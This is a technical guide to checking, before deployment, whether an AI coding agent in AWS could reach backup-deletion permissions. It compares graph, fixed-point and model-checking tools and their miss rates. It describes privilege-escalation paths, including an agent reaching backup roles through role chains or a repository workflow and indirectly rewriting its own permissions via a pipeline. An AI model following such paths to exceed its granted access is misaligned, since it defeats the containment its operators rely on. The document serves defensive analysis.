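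AWS's logs record the subject each time a GitHub job assumes a role. The analyst can compare those entries with the graph and add any missing edges. An edge that nobody has used yet won't appear in the logs, though, so the analyst still needs to check the trust policies.

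## How the paths are computed

Once an analyst has listed the identities, targets and edges, software can search for the paths. Some tools search a finished graph, and others redraw the graph whenever the agent would gain a permission. An analyst can also turn the policies into logical formulas and have a solver look for a path to the target. BloodHound and AWS's analyser both leave out AWS Backup, so an analyst who uses them has to add it.

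### Searching a finished graph

BloodHound began by graphing which accounts could take control of others in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts and computers in a company network. SpecterOps (2026) now puts Active Directory, Entra and AWS into one graph, so a path can start at an account in the company's own network, continue through the matching Entra account and end in an AWS production account.

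The search spreads outwards from the agent's node, one edge at a time. BloodHound's `shortestPath()` query returns a route with the fewest edges. Other routes may exist, so an analyst has to repeat the search after each fix or run a separate one for every principal that can delete backups.

Deciding which edges exist takes far more work. Each call to AWS's policy simulator, `iam:SimulatePrincipalPolicy`, checks one action for one principal in one account. AWSHound instead downloads the policies and evaluates them offline for every action and resource it models. SpecterOps reports that one run on an organization with more than 500 accounts took about 15 minutes of processing and produced roughly 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges.

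AWSHound has 156 kinds of edge, but BloodHound's path search follows only 36. SpecterOps chose the edges that it decided get an attacker somewhere new, and left out reading a stored secret and decrypting data because neither necessarily gives the attacker another identity. A path like the one at PocketOS, where a readable token gave access to something else, would therefore stop at the secret. The search doesn't follow edges to encryption keys either. To find out whether an agent can affect a key, an analyst has to search for paths to the principals that have an edge to that key.

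#### What BloodHound's AWS collectors cover

The AWS collectors cover only part of the target set T. At launch, BloodHound Enterprise's AWS collector covered S3 and KMS but not AWS Backup or RDS. AWSHound, announced three weeks later, doesn't collect AWS Backup or RDS data either, and the next services on its roadmap are unrelated to backups. According to SpecterOps (2026), BloodHound's release of 18 August mainly improved extension management and database performance.

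Even for S3 and KMS, an analyst can't rely on AWSHound's default results. Its S3 collector is off by default, so a company that keeps backups in S3 has to switch it on. The main S3 edges that SpecterOps lists cover reading, writing, full access and changes to the bucket's policy, so the analyst should check separately who can delete old versions or edit lifecycle rules. If AWSHound can't collect a KMS key's policy, it draws no edges for that key, and it can look as if nobody can misuse the key.

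BloodHound Enterprise also lets security teams put *Privilege Zones* around data stores, roles and other assets they want to protect, according to Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026). Once a company has worked out which roles can delete backups, it could put those roles in such a zone.

#### PMapper

Principal Mapper (PMapper) is a free tool that can search for permissions BloodHound has no edge for. According to *Tool Release* (Steringer, 2021), it simulates AWS policies on the analyst's own computer to find which principals can call a given operation. It also finds principals that lack the permission but can act as one that has it, either directly or through a chain. If an analyst searches for `backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint` in the earlier example, PMapper should return User1, RoleA and RoleB, even though only RoleB holds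 the permission.

The version Steringer describes accounts for service control policies and permissions boundaries. It stores resource policies for S3, KMS and two messaging services, but not for backup vaults, so the analyst has to check vault policies separately. It also predates AWS's resource control policies, so it could report a path that one of them now blocks.

#### What a finished graph can miss

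Deletion sometimes requires two permissions that different roles may hold, as it does under a governance-mode vault lock. A path search follows one chain at a time, so in such cases the analyst has to search for each permission and combine the results.

A finished graph can also miss permissions that the agent could give itself. If the agent can become an administrator of the production account, it could grant itself `sts:AssumeRole` and assume any backup role that trusts the whole account. AWSHound draws role-assumption edges only from principals that already have the necessary permission. The search can go through such a principal to the backup role, but if the production account has none, the graph has no path, even though the agent could create one.

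### Redrawing the graph as permissions grow

Hu and Khurshid (2026), in *TAC*, describe a method that recalculates what an attacker can do after each gain. It represents an AWS configuration as a *permission flow graph*:

G = (E, F, A, W)

- E is the set of entities, such as users, groups, roles and services.
- F ⊆ E × E is the set of possible *permission flows*. A flow (e₁, e₂) means that e₂ could receive e₁'s permissions.
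- A gives each entity's current permissions.
- W marks each flow as enabled or disabled.

Permissions flow in the opposite direction to BloodHound's edges. If a user can assume a role, BloodHound draws an edge from the user to the role, but the role's permissions flow to the user.

TAC starts by passing permissions along every enabled flow. It updates each entity e₂ as follows:

A′(e₂) = A(e₂) ∪ ⋃ A(e₁), over all flows (e₁, e₂) in F with W(e₁, e₂) = true

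The algorithm repeats the update until no entity gains a new permission, a state called a *fixed point*. The process must end because the number of permissions is finite and an update never removes one.

After that, TAC considers what the attacker could do with these permissions. Using one may enable a flow that was disabled, in which case TAC runs the updates again. Let G₀ be the graph at the first fixed point, u the entity the attacker controls and l a target permission that u lacks. The configuration allows an escalation if and only if some sequence of permissions p₁, …, pₙ satisfies:

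G₀ →(p₁) G₁ →(p₂) … →(pₙ) Gₙ, where pᵢ ∈ Aᵢ₋₁(u) for every i, and l ∈ Aₙ(u)

In other words, the attacker can use only permissions it has already gained, and it succeeds if it ends up with l.

Hu and Khurshid illustrate the definition with a simplified version of the 2019 Capital One breach. A virtual machine has a role that lets it assume a second role, which can read files in S3. The machine can't read those files at first. When it uses its permission to assume the second role, it enables the flow from that role to itself, and the next update gives it permission to read the files.

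An analyst tracing access to backup deletion can set l to `backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint`, then repeat the analysis for the other permissions in T. The method also covers the case of the administrator in the previous section. Once the agent can grant itself `sts:AssumeRole`, the next step of the analysis includes that permission, which can enable a flow from the backup role.

#### Where the flows come from

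TAC can follow only the flows that its templates describe. Hu and Khurshid produced 219 templates after reviewing more than 14,000 AWS operations by hand. Each template specifies a type of entity that provides permissions, a type that receives them, and the operations that connect the two. For example, `iam:AddUserToGroup` creates a flow from a group to a user. Most of the templates (149) describe cases where a principal gets an AWS service to grant permissions to another entity, as can happen when someone updates a CloudFormation stack. An analyst who read only trust policies would miss these flows.

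The calculation is fast enough for a medium-sized company. The largest real configuration in the tests had 251 entities and 27,939 connections, and TAC finished in under 40 seconds. For much larger organizations, Hu and Khurshid suggest dividing the graph by account or organizational unit. This could miss threats to a separate backup account, because the paths into it cross the boundary between accounts. The analyst would need to keep those paths in the graph.

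According to Hu and Khurshid, every path that TAC reports is real. This is hard to guarantee for backups because the update formula combines all of an entity's permissions into one set, while AWS checks each request against a single identity's policies. The combined set can therefore produce the false path described earlier, in which separate roles hold S3's bypass and delete permissions. The formula also has no term for a Deny, so a program has to apply every Deny before it fills in A. If the agent could remove a Deny from a vault's policy, the analyst would have to add that as another way to gain permissions.

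A second version of TAC is for outside auditors whose customers won't share their whole configuration. It queries the customer about whether a particular entity has a particular permission, and the customer can decline to answer. This can find a path without exposing much of the configuration, but it may miss one if the customer declines a query that would have revealed it.

Hu and Khurshid say that PMapper covers only chains of users and roles and misses paths through running code. That claim seems too strong, because Steringer lists a built-in check for escalation through SSM, a service that can run commands on virtual machines.

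### Turning policies into logic

A solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. AWS uses solvers in IAM Access Analyzer, a service that reports who has access to a customer's resources. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, a technology called Zelkova translates policies into logical statements and uses several solvers to answer increasingly specific questions about them.

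*External access findings* show resources that someone outside a chosen *zone of trust* can use. The zone can be one account or a whole organization. If a company sets the zone to the backup account alone, Access Analyzer should report any role there that trusts the production account. It wouldn't report that role if the zone were the whole organization, because both accounts would be inside it. Even with the narrower zone, it wouldn't show which production principals can use the role, because it doesn't examine accounts outside the zone.

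*Internal access findings* show which users and roles inside the zone can access resources the customer has selected. Access Analyzer computes them by combining identity policies, resource policies, permissions boundaries, SCPs and RCPs. AWS says Access Analyzer repeats the analysis daily and lists the actions each principal may perform. It can't produce these findings for an organization with more than 70,000 users and roles.

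At launch, AWS said internal findings covered S3 buckets, RDS snapshots and tables in DynamoDB, its non-relational database service. AWS's *InternalAccessAnalysisRuleCriteria* now also lists DynamoDB streams, which record changes to tables, and S3 directory buckets, a separate bucket type. AWS Backup's vaults and recovery points aren't on that list. The same page has a longer list of "valid values" that includes disk snapshots, encryption keys and IAM roles, but internal analysers don't support those yet, so an analyst who read only the longer list could think Access Analyzer had checked the company's disk snapshots.

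Internal findings probably don't follow role chains. AWS mentions "complex access paths", but describes these as combinations of identity and resource policies that give one principal access. It doesn't mention a principal gaining access by assuming a role. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, point out that Zelkova analyses an organization's current state, not the steps an attacker could take to change it. They wrote this before AWS launched internal findings, but nothing in AWS's description suggests the method has changed.

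An analyst can use Access Analyzer's findings as the last part of a trace. If the backups are RDS snapshots, Access Analyzer can list the principals that are allowed to delete them. A graph search can then look for paths from the agent to each one.

#### Bounded model checking

Shevrin and Margalit use a solver to search for the steps as well. Their program describes AWS as a series of states. A state records which credentials the attacker has and whether each policy is unchanged, rewritten or deleted. To look for an attack with k steps, the program builds a formula of this form:

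Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Target(sₖ)

*Start* describes the company's current configuration and the attacker's first credentials. *Step* is true if AWS would allow a request in one state and that request would lead to the next state. *Target* is true if the attacker can perform the target action. If the solver finds values that make the whole formula true, those values describe an attack. Otherwise, the program increases k and tries again. This method is called *bounded model checking* because the program stops at a chosen number of steps.

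In one example, an administrator role can manage the roles in its department, but a Deny prevents it from changing itself. A storage bucket's policy blocks the whole department. The program finds a path because the administrator can create a new role that the Deny doesn't cover, and the new role can remove the bucket's policy. A company that relies on a vault policy to prevent backup deletion could have the same weakness. The program would find it only if someone had added AWS Backup's policy permissions to the actions it models.

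This method can also represent lost permissions. In AWS, a principal may attach a policy that allows one action and denies another, so a single step can both add and remove access. TAC's update formula only adds access. A method that treats lost permissions as still available can report false paths, but it won't miss real ones for that reason. When checking an isolation claim, reporting a false path is a safer error than missing a real one.

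A governance lock is easy to model. The vault starts locked, one action removes the lock, and the delete action works only afterwards. The solver can use different roles for the two actions, so the analyst doesn't have to combine separate searches. The model has no clock, so it can't represent a vault lock's grace time or the waiting period before KMS deletes a key. The analyst would instead have to run it once with the lock removable and once with it permanent.

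Shevrin and Margalit keep the problem manageable by simplifying it:

- An attacker who can rewrite a policy always makes it as permissive as possible.
- The attacker can create only a fixed number of new resources.
- If the program can't evaluate a condition, it assumes that an Allow applies and a Deny doesn't, as AWSHound does.

On a laptop, the program found paths of up to five steps in accounts with as many as 700 resources in under 40 seconds. Searching several accounts took longer. According to the paper's summary, the program can handle tens of accounts in under a minute, but the measured times were 63 seconds for ten accounts and 389 seconds for 80, both for paths of only two steps. A security team that repeats the search for every permission in T would need to allow for these run times.

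A security team at a large financial institution also tried the program on about 100 accounts that weren't yet in production. The team ran 141 searches, and 99 of them found at least one way to reach the target. About 60% of the results were principals that could reach the target in one step, some of them legitimately. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. In one case, someone had copied a policy from another account without changing the account numbers, so a Deny in it had no effect. A company that copies its backup protections from one account to another could easily make the same mistake.

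The other 42 searches found no path within ten steps. Shevrin and Margalit conclude that those targets were unreachable, but they note that an empty result doesn't rule out a longer path. Model checking can sometimes prove that no path of any length exists, but they didn't include such proofs in their program. Their targets were in S3 and a messaging service, so the trial didn't test the program on AWS Backup.

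### Adding backup vaults to BloodHound

BloodHound can search for paths to a backup vault if an analyst adds the vault as a custom node. SpecterOps' *Graph Data Overview* explains that the new nodes and edges go into a JSON file. A second file, called a *schema*, defines their kinds.

1. Define a node kind for vaults, such as `BK_Vault`, and an edge kind for each effect on a backup, such as `BK_CanDelete`, `BK_CanShortenRetention` and `BK_CanRemoveLock`. SpecterOps allows only letters, numbers and underscores in the names of edge kinds.
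2. Set `is_traversable` to true for each edge kind. According to SpecterOps, the path search ignores edges without this setting, so the new edges could appear in the graph without ever appearing in a path.
3. Find every principal that has one of the relevant permissions. PMapper can produce a first list, and the analyst can then check it against each vault's policy and any RCPs.
4. Create one node for each vault and draw an edge to it from each of those principals. Use the identifiers that the AWS collector already uses for the principals.
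5. Install the schema, upload the data and search from the agent to each vault.

SpecterOps says that BloodHound produces only a generic graph without a schema, and that the node kind in the data has to match the one in the schema. Installing a schema requires administrator rights in BloodHound, so the person doing the trace may need help installing it.

Storing the lock mode and the `LockDate` on the vault's node lets anyone looking at a path see whether the lock is permanent. The analyst should test the graph with a principal known to be able to delete backups. If the search finds no path from that principal to the vault, something is wrong with the data.

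The same steps work for RDS snapshots, disk snapshots and other targets that the collectors omit. The edges reflect the policies as they were on the day the analyst read them. If a policy changes, the analyst has to recreate the edges, because rerunning AWSHound won't update them.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in its production account and keeps its backups in a vault in a separate backup account. The vault has no lock at first. No Deny statement, permissions boundary or organization-wide policy blocks the requests below, and the agent has no other relevant access.

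| From | To | Why the edge exists |
|---|---|---|
| Role A, the agent's role | Role C, a deployment role | A may assume C |
| Role C | Role L, used by Lambda functions | C may create a function, pass L to it and run it |
| Role L | Role B, in the backup account | L may assume B, and B trusts the whole production account |
| Role A | A code repository | The agent can push changes to it |
| The repository | Role R, in the backup account | A workflow there assumes R without anyone's approval |

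Role B has `backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint` for the backups in the vault. Role R has `backup:UpdateRecoveryPointLifecycle`, so it can shorten their retention. The starting set S contains only role A. In each round, the search adds whatever is one edge away from the nodes it has already reached:

| Round | Newly reached | Permissions in T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Role A | None |
| 1 | Role C and the repository | None |
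| 2 | Role L and role R | `backup:UpdateRecoveryPointLifecycle` |
| 3 | Role B | `backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint` |
| 4 | Nothing | None |

The search stops after round 4. The result is:

R(S) ∩ T = {`backup:UpdateRecoveryPointLifecycle`, `backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint`}

The isolation claim is therefore false, and there are two separate paths to fix. A shortest-path search from A to the vault would return only the path through role R, because it has fewer edges. A scan limited to AWS would find only the path through role B, because it wouldn't cover the agent's push access to the repository.

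Suppose the company relies on the AWS scan. It changes B's trust policy so that the policy names only the role its backup operators use. Role L still has permission to assume B, but a request from another account also needs the trust policy to allow it. The analyst runs the full search again:

| Round | Newly reached | Permissions in T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Role A | None |
| 1 | Role C and the repository | None |
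| 2 | Role L and role R | `backup:UpdateRecoveryPointLifecycle` |
| 3 | Nothing | None |

Role B is no longer reachable, but R(S) ∩ T still contains `backup:UpdateRecoveryPointLifecycle`. The agent could use the workflow to shorten the backups' retention and let AWS delete them. The AWS scan would now find nothing, so the company could wrongly believe it had fixed the problem.

The change to B's trust policy works only while the agent can't reach the operators' role. For example, if role C could pass that role to a function, B would be reachable again. To close the path through R, the company could restrict R's trust policy to a protected branch that the agent can't change without approval. It could also remove the retention permission from R if the workflow doesn't need it. Another search would then find no permission in T.

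The company could instead put a lock on the vault. The table shows what the agent could do under each type of lock. The last column applies if the company has narrowed B's trust policy but role R also has `backup:DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration`.

| Vault lock | Original policies | B's trust policy narrowed | B narrowed, but R can remove locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Delete backups through B; shorten retention through R | Shorten retention through R | Shorten retention through R |
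| Removable (governance mode) | Neither | Neither | Remove the lock, then shorten retention through R |
| Permanent (compliance mode, after the grace time) | Neither, until a backup's retention period ends | Neither, until a backup's retention period ends | Neither, until a backup's retention period ends |

The removable lock works in the first two cases only because none of the roles the agent can reach has permission to remove it. An administrator could easily change that by accident, for example by giving role R `backup:*` to fix a failing workflow. R could then remove the lock and delete the backups directly.

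## How many known paths the tools miss

The search in the worked example was reliable because the tables listed every edge. A scanner has to identify the edges from a company's policies, and every scanner covers only some of the ways an AWS principal can gain access. To measure how many paths a scanner misses, testers create escalation paths, run the scanner and count the paths it reports. The *false-negative rate* is the number of missed paths divided by the number present. Published rates range from 0% to over 90%, depending on the tool and on who chose the paths.

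### Results on the public test set

Three tests used the same 31 paths, which the security company Bishop Fox built for practice and testing. Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* compared four free tools on them in September 2021. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) compares five scanners on those 31, one path added to the set later, and 25 others. Hu and Khurshid compared TAC, their own detector, with three older tools on the original 31.

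The table shows how many of these paths each tool found. A dash means the test didn't include the tool.

| Tool | Bishop Fox, 2021 (31 paths) | haitmg.pl, 2026 (32 paths) | Hu and Khurshid, 2026 (31 paths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | – | – | 31 |
| Prowler, a compliance scanner | – | 31 | – |
| cloud-audit, an escalation scanner | – | 28 | – |
| PMapper | 22 | 14 | 22 |
| Pacu, a toolkit for penetration testers | 21 | – | 21 |
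| Cloudsplaining, a policy reviewer | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| AWSPX, a graph tool | 14 | – | – |
| CloudFox, a reconnaissance tool | – | 1 | – |

CloudFox's score means little, because it lists resources for a person to study and doesn't try to detect escalation.

Hu and Khurshid report false-negative rates of 29%, 32% and 39% for PMapper, Pacu and Cloudsplaining. On 31 paths, these rates match Bishop Fox's 2021 counts exactly, so this part of their evaluation adds little new information about the older tools.

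In 2021, the tools together missed three of the 31 paths. PMapper and Pacu between them found the other 28. One of the three missed paths was updating a CloudFormation stack, which a deployment agent may well be allowed to do. Prowler found all three in 2026.

These tools would probably score lower in a company's own accounts. Bishop Fox tested each path with all the permissions in one policy and every prerequisite in place. AWSPX and Cloudsplaining examined one policy at a time, so they missed paths where a principal gets `iam:PassRole` from one policy and `ec2:RunInstances` from another. The set of test paths has also been public since 2021, and Bishop Fox encouraged developers to test their tools on it.

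### Newer paths

The gaps are wider for newer paths. In December 2025, Datadog Security Labs reported that 27 of the 65 paths in its library (42%) went undetected by every open-source tool it had evaluated. Datadog's article doesn't give a score for each tool, but each path's entry in the library lists the tools that detect it, with links to the relevant source code where possible. The 42% depends on Datadog counting variants as separate paths. For example, changing a Lambda function's code is one path, and changing the code with permission to run the function is another.

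haitmg.pl provides scores for each tool on a different selection of paths. The last column of this table covers the three paths in which a principal reaches an administrator role by assuming one, two or three roles in a row.

| Scanner | All paths (57) | Newer paths (25) | Role assumption (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloud-audit | 53 | 25 | 2 |
| Prowler | 37 | 6 | 0 |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 | 0 | 0 |
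| PMapper | 19 | 5 | 3 |
| CloudFox | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The benchmark's author maintains cloud-audit and took the 25 newer paths from its catalogue, so cloud-audit's perfect score on them is expected. The author discloses this and promises to repeat the test on Datadog's 65 paths and publish the result even if cloud-audit does badly. On the 32 paths from Bishop Fox's set, Prowler found the most, with 31. The newer paths are still useful for judging the other four scanners, which together missed 15 of them.

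Some of the newer paths matter especially to companies that use AI agents. Only cloud-audit found the path in which a principal creates an agent in Bedrock, AWS's AI service, and passes a role to it. According to Datadog, PMapper misses a similar path, in which a principal creates an AgentCore code interpreter and passes a role to it. If a company's agents can create other agents or interpreters, an analyst should check these permissions by hand.

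The benchmark's scores may contain errors. Its author searched each tool's output for the names of the test resources and methods. CloudFox prints the name of every role, so it first scored 36 paths, which the author corrected to 4. The author warns that other scores may need similar corrections. The article also says in one place that PMapper found paths through the AWS data services Glue and Data Pipeline, but its results table marks those paths as missed.

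The author's defence of two of cloud-audit's misses is also doubtful. In those tests, a principal can add permissions to a role but can't assume it, so cloud-audit treats the path as unusable. That makes sense for a user, but Bishop Fox built each path for both a user and a role, and a role that can add permissions to itself doesn't need to assume any role to use them. Agents in AWS often run as roles, so an analyst using cloud-audit should check separately for roles that can add permissions to themselves.

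### Why PMapper finds chains that others miss

In the benchmark's longest chain, a principal assumes three roles in a row to reach an administrator. Prowler and Cloudsplaining look for dangerous permissions in policies, and a policy that only lets one role assume another may seem harmless. PMapper finds the chain because it draws the principals as a graph and follows the edges between them. CloudFox shows which roles are administrators and which principals they trust, so a person could work out the chain from its tables. cloud-audit can also follow chains and found the two-role one. According to haitmg.pl, it missed the longest because it skips users who are already administrators, and that chain starts from one.

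PMapper ranks low overall partly because its escalation search is narrow. According to *Principal Mapper (PMapper)*, a description on the DEF CON security conference's forum, the search looks for non-administrator principals that can reach an administrator. Several of the benchmark's newer paths have other results, such as removing someone's multi-factor authentication or reading a stored secret. PMapper's latest release also predates some of the services involved.

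A tool's ability to follow chains of roles matters more than its total score when an agent might reach a backup role. In the worked example, the path inside AWS went from role A through roles C and L to role B. Prowler found 31 of 32 paths, but the one it missed was the only such chain in that set. A company would do better to run a graph tool alongside a scanner with a longer list of escalation methods than to choose Prowler for its score.

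### TAC's results on larger configurations

Bishop Fox's test configurations average only two entities each, so Hu and Khurshid had OpenAI's model gpt-5.4-mini write 2,500 larger ones, averaging 137 entities and 1,282 permissions. They checked each by hand, used 2,000 to train the version of TAC that queries customers, and kept 500 for testing. They also tested the tools on two real configurations from a cloud security startup, both with paths of at least five steps.

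| Test set | TAC | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 synthetic configurations | 0% missed | 12% missed | 20% missed | 26% missed |
| 2 real configurations | 0% missed | 100% missed | 100% missed | 100% missed |

Hu and Khurshid argue that TAC's consistent results on the synthetic, public and real sets rule out overfitting to one set of examples. That seems too strong, because they used the same AWS documentation and earlier studies of attacks to write TAC's templates and to generate the synthetic configurations. A kind of path missing from those sources would probably be missing from both the tool and the test. TAC's 0% therefore shows that it handles documented kinds of path well, even in large configurations, but is weak evidence of how it handles undocumented ones.

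The two real configurations are too few to give a reliable false-negative rate. If they were a random sample from real companies, a tool with false-negative rate m would find both paths with probability (1 − m)² and miss both with probability m². TAC would have at least a 5% chance of finding both even if its rate were as high as 77%, and the older tools would have at least a 5% chance of missing both even if theirs were only 23%.

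The older tools may still do much worse on long paths, because a tool has to detect every step to find the whole path. If a tool detects each step with probability c, independently of the others, it finds a path of k steps with probability cᵏ, which is about 33% for c = 0.8 and k = 5. Real steps aren't independent, since a tool that can detect one kind of role assumption will detect it every time, but the chance of missing at least one step still grows with path length.

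Hu and Khurshid also write that "every existing detector fails" on the real configurations, although they tested only three detectors. They left out Prowler, and they couldn't test Shevrin and Margalit's model checker because its code isn't public.

### Conflicting accounts of PMapper

Hu and Khurshid say PMapper misses three whole categories of escalation: taking over credentials, running code as another identity, and getting a service to grant permissions to another entity. Other sources contradict them on all three.

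Hu and Khurshid's example of taking over credentials is creating an access key for another user. Palo Alto Networks' *IAM-Deescalate* describes a tool that takes its paths from PMapper, and its sample report shows a user who can escalate this way. *Releases*, NCC Group's release notes for PMapper, covers the other two categories. Version 1.1.3 fixed a false negative for access through existing Lambda functions, which is Hu and Khurshid's example of running code. Version 1.1.4 fixed paths that involve updating a CloudFormation stack, which is their example of getting a service to grant permissions.

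Hu and Khurshid's results don't fit the claim either. On a plain reading of their definitions, Bishop Fox's 31 paths include three that take over credentials, six that run code on an existing resource and one that updates a stack. A tool that missed all three categories would miss at least those ten paths, but Hu and Khurshid report that PMapper missed 29% of the 31, which is nine. Bishop Fox credited PMapper with finding five of the ten. PMapper probably covers part of the first two categories, so Hu and Khurshid's count of its misses may be right even though their explanation is wrong.

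The 2021 and 2026 tests also gave different results for PMapper. Bishop Fox reported that version 1.1.3 found 22 paths, but haitmg.pl lists nine of them as missed by version 1.1.5. In six of the nine, the principal can attach or write policies. PMapper may have classified these principals as administrators, because they can give themselves any permission, and so left them out of its list of non-administrators who can escalate. Version 1.1.5 has a separate query for such principals, `wrongadmin`.

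That explanation is incomplete, because haitmg.pl lists `iam:CreatePolicyVersion` among the paths PMapper detects, and that permission can give a principal the same power. Another of the nine, the access-key path, appears in the sample report from IAM-Deescalate, which also uses PMapper 1.1.5, but with two files replaced. The benchmark therefore probably undercounts the paths PMapper detects. An analyst using PMapper should run `wrongadmin` as well as the usual escalation query, and can check whether PMapper covers a particular path by following the source links in Datadog's library.

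### Which scanners are still maintained

PMapper, the oldest of the scanners that can follow chains, is becoming hard to run. haitmg.pl reports that its last release was in January 2022, that it doesn't work with Python 3.10 or later, and that nobody had fixed this by April 2026. It still runs under Python 3.9. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, shows a change to PMapper's repository in August 2024 and doesn't list the project as archived.

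Fennerr's separately developed copy of *Principal Mapper* adds a query for access from outside accounts. It can also import users, groups and account assignments from IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service. These imports could help with an agent that uses an employee's login, because SpecterOps says AWSHound doesn't collect those assignments.

Tools built on PMapper also miss the paths that PMapper misses. One such tool, IAM-Deescalate, reads PMapper's text descriptions to work out why an edge exists, and Palo Alto Networks warns that it will probably fail if those descriptions change.

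A recent release doesn't guarantee an up-to-date list of paths. Cloudsplaining had a release in October 2025, but according to haitmg.pl, its list of escalation methods has hardly grown since about 2020. This is consistent with Cloudsplaining's score of zero on the 25 newer paths. An analyst should therefore check when a tool's developers last added escalation methods, as well as when they last released it.

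AWSHound appeared in August 2026, after the benchmark. SpecterOps compares its design with those of older tools but gives no detection rate. SpecterOps also says it hasn't checked how thoroughly PMapper evaluates policies.

### False alarms and backup deletion

None of the four tests measures how many false alarms a tool would produce in a large organization. Hu and Khurshid state that all the tools they tested have perfect precision, meaning every path the tools report is real, but they argue this from how the tools work and didn't measure it. Every configuration in their test contains a real path, so the test can't show how often a tool reports an escalation in an account that has none.

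Bishop Fox found that in 2021, Pacu and Cloudsplaining reported possible escalations without checking whether the permission applied to a useful resource or whether a suitable role existed. Cloudsplaining also missed a Deny that was in a different policy from the Allow. Of the four tools Bishop Fox tested, only PMapper took service control policies into account, and none could evaluate conditions automatically. Its test set includes configurations designed to trigger such false alarms, but the results show only which problems each tool handles and don't give a false-alarm rate.

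Even a low error rate could create a lot of work in a large graph. If one in a thousand of the 10.5 million edges from SpecterOps' large run were wrong, the graph would contain about 10,500 false edges. SpecterOps doesn't report how many were wrong, and asks users to tell it about paths they don't believe. Shevrin and Margalit's trial at a financial institution doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, because some findings that needed no fix were real paths the institution had intended to allow.

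The tests also don't give a detection rate for paths that end in backup deletion. A scanner might detect every step to a backup role and still not report the path, because the role isn't an administrator. A tool can also cover the target but miss a step on the way to it. AWSHound, for example, has edges for principals that can change an encryption key's policy, but SpecterOps says it draws none if the key and the principal belong to different accounts. So it would miss an agent in the production account with direct permission to change the policy of a key in the backup account.

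TAC's evaluation comes closest to measuring this, because any permission can be a task's target. However, Hu and Khurshid's example assets are payment data, medical records and source code, and they don't report separate results for different kinds of target.

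## What a clean result proves before deployment

After an analyst closes every path the tools report, the next search from the agent's identities to the actions in T should find nothing. The company then has to decide whether that result is enough to let the agent into its cloud. One confirmed path refutes the isolation claim, but an empty result supports it only for the identities, edges and targets in the model.

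Write Sₘ, Eₘ and Tₘ for the starting identities, edges and targets in the model, and S, E and T for the real ones. An empty result proves isolation if the model leaves nothing out:

S ⊆ Sₘ, E ⊆ Eₘ and T ⊆ Tₘ

The model may contain too much, because a person can dismiss any false paths that result.

How far a clean result should reassure a company also depends on how likely a path was to begin with. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a path exists, and m the tool's false-negative rate. If a person weeds out the false alarms, the probability that a path exists despite a clean result is:

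pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Shevrin and Margalit's program found a path in 99 of 141 searches at a financial institution, which suggests a probability of about 70% that a path exists before any check is run. PMapper missed 29% of the paths in Bishop Fox's public set. If a tool with that miss rate finds no path, the probability that one exists is still about 40%. With a 5% miss rate, it would be about 10%. This is only an illustration, because the 70% and 29% figures come from different targets and different kinds of path.

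The formula applies to the first search. If that search finds paths, the company closes them and searches again. The second search will probably find nothing, even if the tool missed other paths, because the company has closed the ones the tool can find. Rerunning the same tool shows that the repairs worked, but it gives almost no evidence about paths the tool can't detect. A long list of findings from the first search is a reason to expect more paths that the tool missed. A second tool with different coverage is a better check for them.

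### Closing the gaps in the model

The simplest gap is an account or service that nobody collected. AWS warns, for example, that an external access analyser covers only resources in the region where the customer switched it on. A company with backups in two regions therefore needs two analysers. The remedy is a coverage list that the person approving the agent signs together with the result. For the company in the worked example, it might look like this:

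| Source | What the analyst collected | What is missing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production account | Users, roles and policies | Secrets in functions' settings | Scan for secrets before release |
| Backup account | Roles, trust policies and vault policies in one region | A second region that holds copies | Collect before release |
| GitHub | Push access, branch rules and environment rules | Nothing known | Accept |
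| Management account | Nothing | Who can change SCPs or enter the backup account | Collect before release |

Vendors' own lists of gaps also belong here. For Microsoft's agents, an analyst could copy here the relationships that Shamir says BloodHound doesn't model yet.

When a tool can't evaluate a condition, the analyst should keep any path that might be open, as AWSHound does, then review it by hand. AWS says its external access analyser similarly reports access in the rare cases where it can't fully determine whether a policy grants it. In the review, the analyst mainly needs to establish whether the agent can satisfy the condition. A rule that limits requests to the company's network, for example, doesn't stop an agent that runs on that network.

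AWS's policy simulator can wrongly show that an agent is unable to delete backups. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* explains that the user has to supply most of the values that conditions refer to, and that the simulator denies the action if a value doesn't satisfy the condition. An analyst who enters the wrong network address could therefore get a denial when the agent's real request would be allowed.

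A graph of policies doesn't include secrets unless someone adds them, so PocketOS's domain token would have been missing from one. The analyst should run a secret scanner inside the environment where the agent will work, with the agent's own file access, and add every live credential to S. Scanning a colleague's laptop or an earlier container isn't a substitute, because the files may differ.

#### Changes after the scan

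A clean result describes the policies on the day the analyst collected them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from five countries, six agencies in all, gives the example of a company that grants a procurement agent broad access and reviews its permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust it. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow then inherits its privileges and can change contracts and approve payments.

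The guidance recommends regular audits for drift, meaning gradual changes in permissions. For backups, it would be safer to rerun the search on every policy change, preferably before the change takes effect, because monitoring afterwards involves a delay. AWS says its external access findings can take up to 30 minutes to reflect a changed policy, and up to 24 hours for a change to a resource control policy.

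Some changes don't involve a cloud policy, such as a new token in a file or push access to another repository. A nightly search would find most of these if it included a fresh secret scan and current GitHub data.

The agent may also change its own permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate says developers should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, but a coding agent might do so indirectly. If its job includes editing infrastructure code and a pipeline deploys that code without review, the agent can write itself a new policy. Rerunning the search would reveal the new permission only after the agent had it. The analyst should therefore include these possible changes in the initial graph, as edges from the agent to everything the pipeline's role could give it.

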